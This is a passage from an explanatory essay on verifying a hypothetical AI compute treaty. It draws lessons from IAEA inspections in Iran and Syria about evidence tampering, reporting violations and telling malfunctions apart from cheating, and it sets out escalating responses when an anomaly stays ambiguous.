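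An examiner of model weights would face similar delays. To test whether two models share a secret ancestor, the examiner may need weights from a company in a third country, which has no obligation to supply them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so the disputed model would be out of date before a four-year investigation ended.

Iran also damaged some of the evidence. In March 2003, it refused to let inspectors take samples at a workshop in Tehran. It moved equipment out and renovated part of the building, so when inspectors took samples there in August, they could no longer examine the equipment in place. For model weights, hashes lodged during training offer some protection against this kind of tampering.

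The most useful lesson may be that the IAEA reported violations before it had an answer about the particles. By November 2004, it had concluded that Iran had failed to report imported uranium, the use of uranium gas in centrifuge tests, and several facilities. The examiner in the invented dispute could do the same. Under the draft treaty, a party must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP. Training a model with 70 billion weights passes that threshold after about 24 billion tokens, which is very little text for a model of that size. If the smuggled model belongs to the accused government, is newer than the treaty and appears in no declaration, the government has almost certainly broken the reporting rule. The examiner could report that violation without proving how far the run exceeded the ceiling.

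Physical evidence can count against the accused. *IAEA Disputes Syrian Uranium Claims*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the IAEA twice found the Syrian government's explanations for uranium contamination there inconsistent with the agency's own findings.

### Malfunction or cheating

Some anomalies are accidents. At Fordow, where Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, inspectors found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%. Such a spike could be accidental, although this one was relatively large, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (*Iran has uranium particles enriched to near bomb grade*). In an AI inspection, a failed hash check could come from tampering, a storage fault or a bug in the examiner's software.

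According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but the threat of detection loses force if a cheat can blame malfunctions. Under a rule Cankaya borrows from cryptography, a cheat who must stay hidden is deterred when the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. For example, if a government values a violation at 10 units, would lose 50 if caught, and has a 30% chance of being detected, its expected loss is 15, which is enough to deter it. If it can pass off half of the detections as faults, the expected loss falls to 7.5, which is not.

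He proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them, and agreeing on a series of steps that ends with the anomaly attributed to either error or malice. He does not specify those steps and asks readers to suggest them.

Weights make some faults easy to recognise. If three custodians hold copies of the deposit and only one copy fails its hash check, the likely cause is damaged storage. Comparing the copies would test this, because damage should alter only a few weights, whereas retraining changes nearly all of them. Inspectors can also compare the rate of replay mismatches with the rate in trials with honest operators. If those trials produced two mismatches in every 10,000 replays, an operator with 20 in every 10,000 would need to explain the difference. Random faults should affect all kinds of work, so mismatches that occur only with one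 model, or only at night, are more suspicious than the same number spread evenly.

When the cause remains unclear, Baker and colleagues suggest responses of increasing severity. The examiner can first ask for clarification. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that favour doing this through a permanent commission of experts from both sides. In the invented dispute, the commission could ask whether the engineers reuse starting weights. If the answer isn't convincing, the agency can investigate the suspicious site or team more closely, for example by checking a larger random sample of its work. Because closer investigation is costly and disruptive, it also gives the inspected party a reason to keep good records.

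After that, the parties could allow tests that output more information, or let more people read the suspected party's confidential declarations, starting with its own relevant employees. In an extreme case, the agency could demand that the suspected party switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, which would be very expensive. A voluntary pause may not hold. In June 2003 the IAEA's board encouraged Iran not to introduce nuclear material at the Natanz pilot plant until it had resolved the open questions, but Iran began introducing it on 25 June.

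The last option is a partial penalty for an ambiguous finding, so that a government can't build up a serious violation from many small ones that it explains away. In the example above, imposing half the full penalty for each detection that the government blames on a fault would raise the expected penalty for cheating from 7.5 to 11.25, enough to deter it. But honest governments would also be penalized for real faults, so they would accept the rule only if trials had shown that faults are rare.

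A party could also try to end an investigation by refusing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspections offer a precedent for presuming a violation when a party refuses, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a breach. The accused government would then lose more by withholding its training records than by showing them to the examiner, unless the records proved the accusation.
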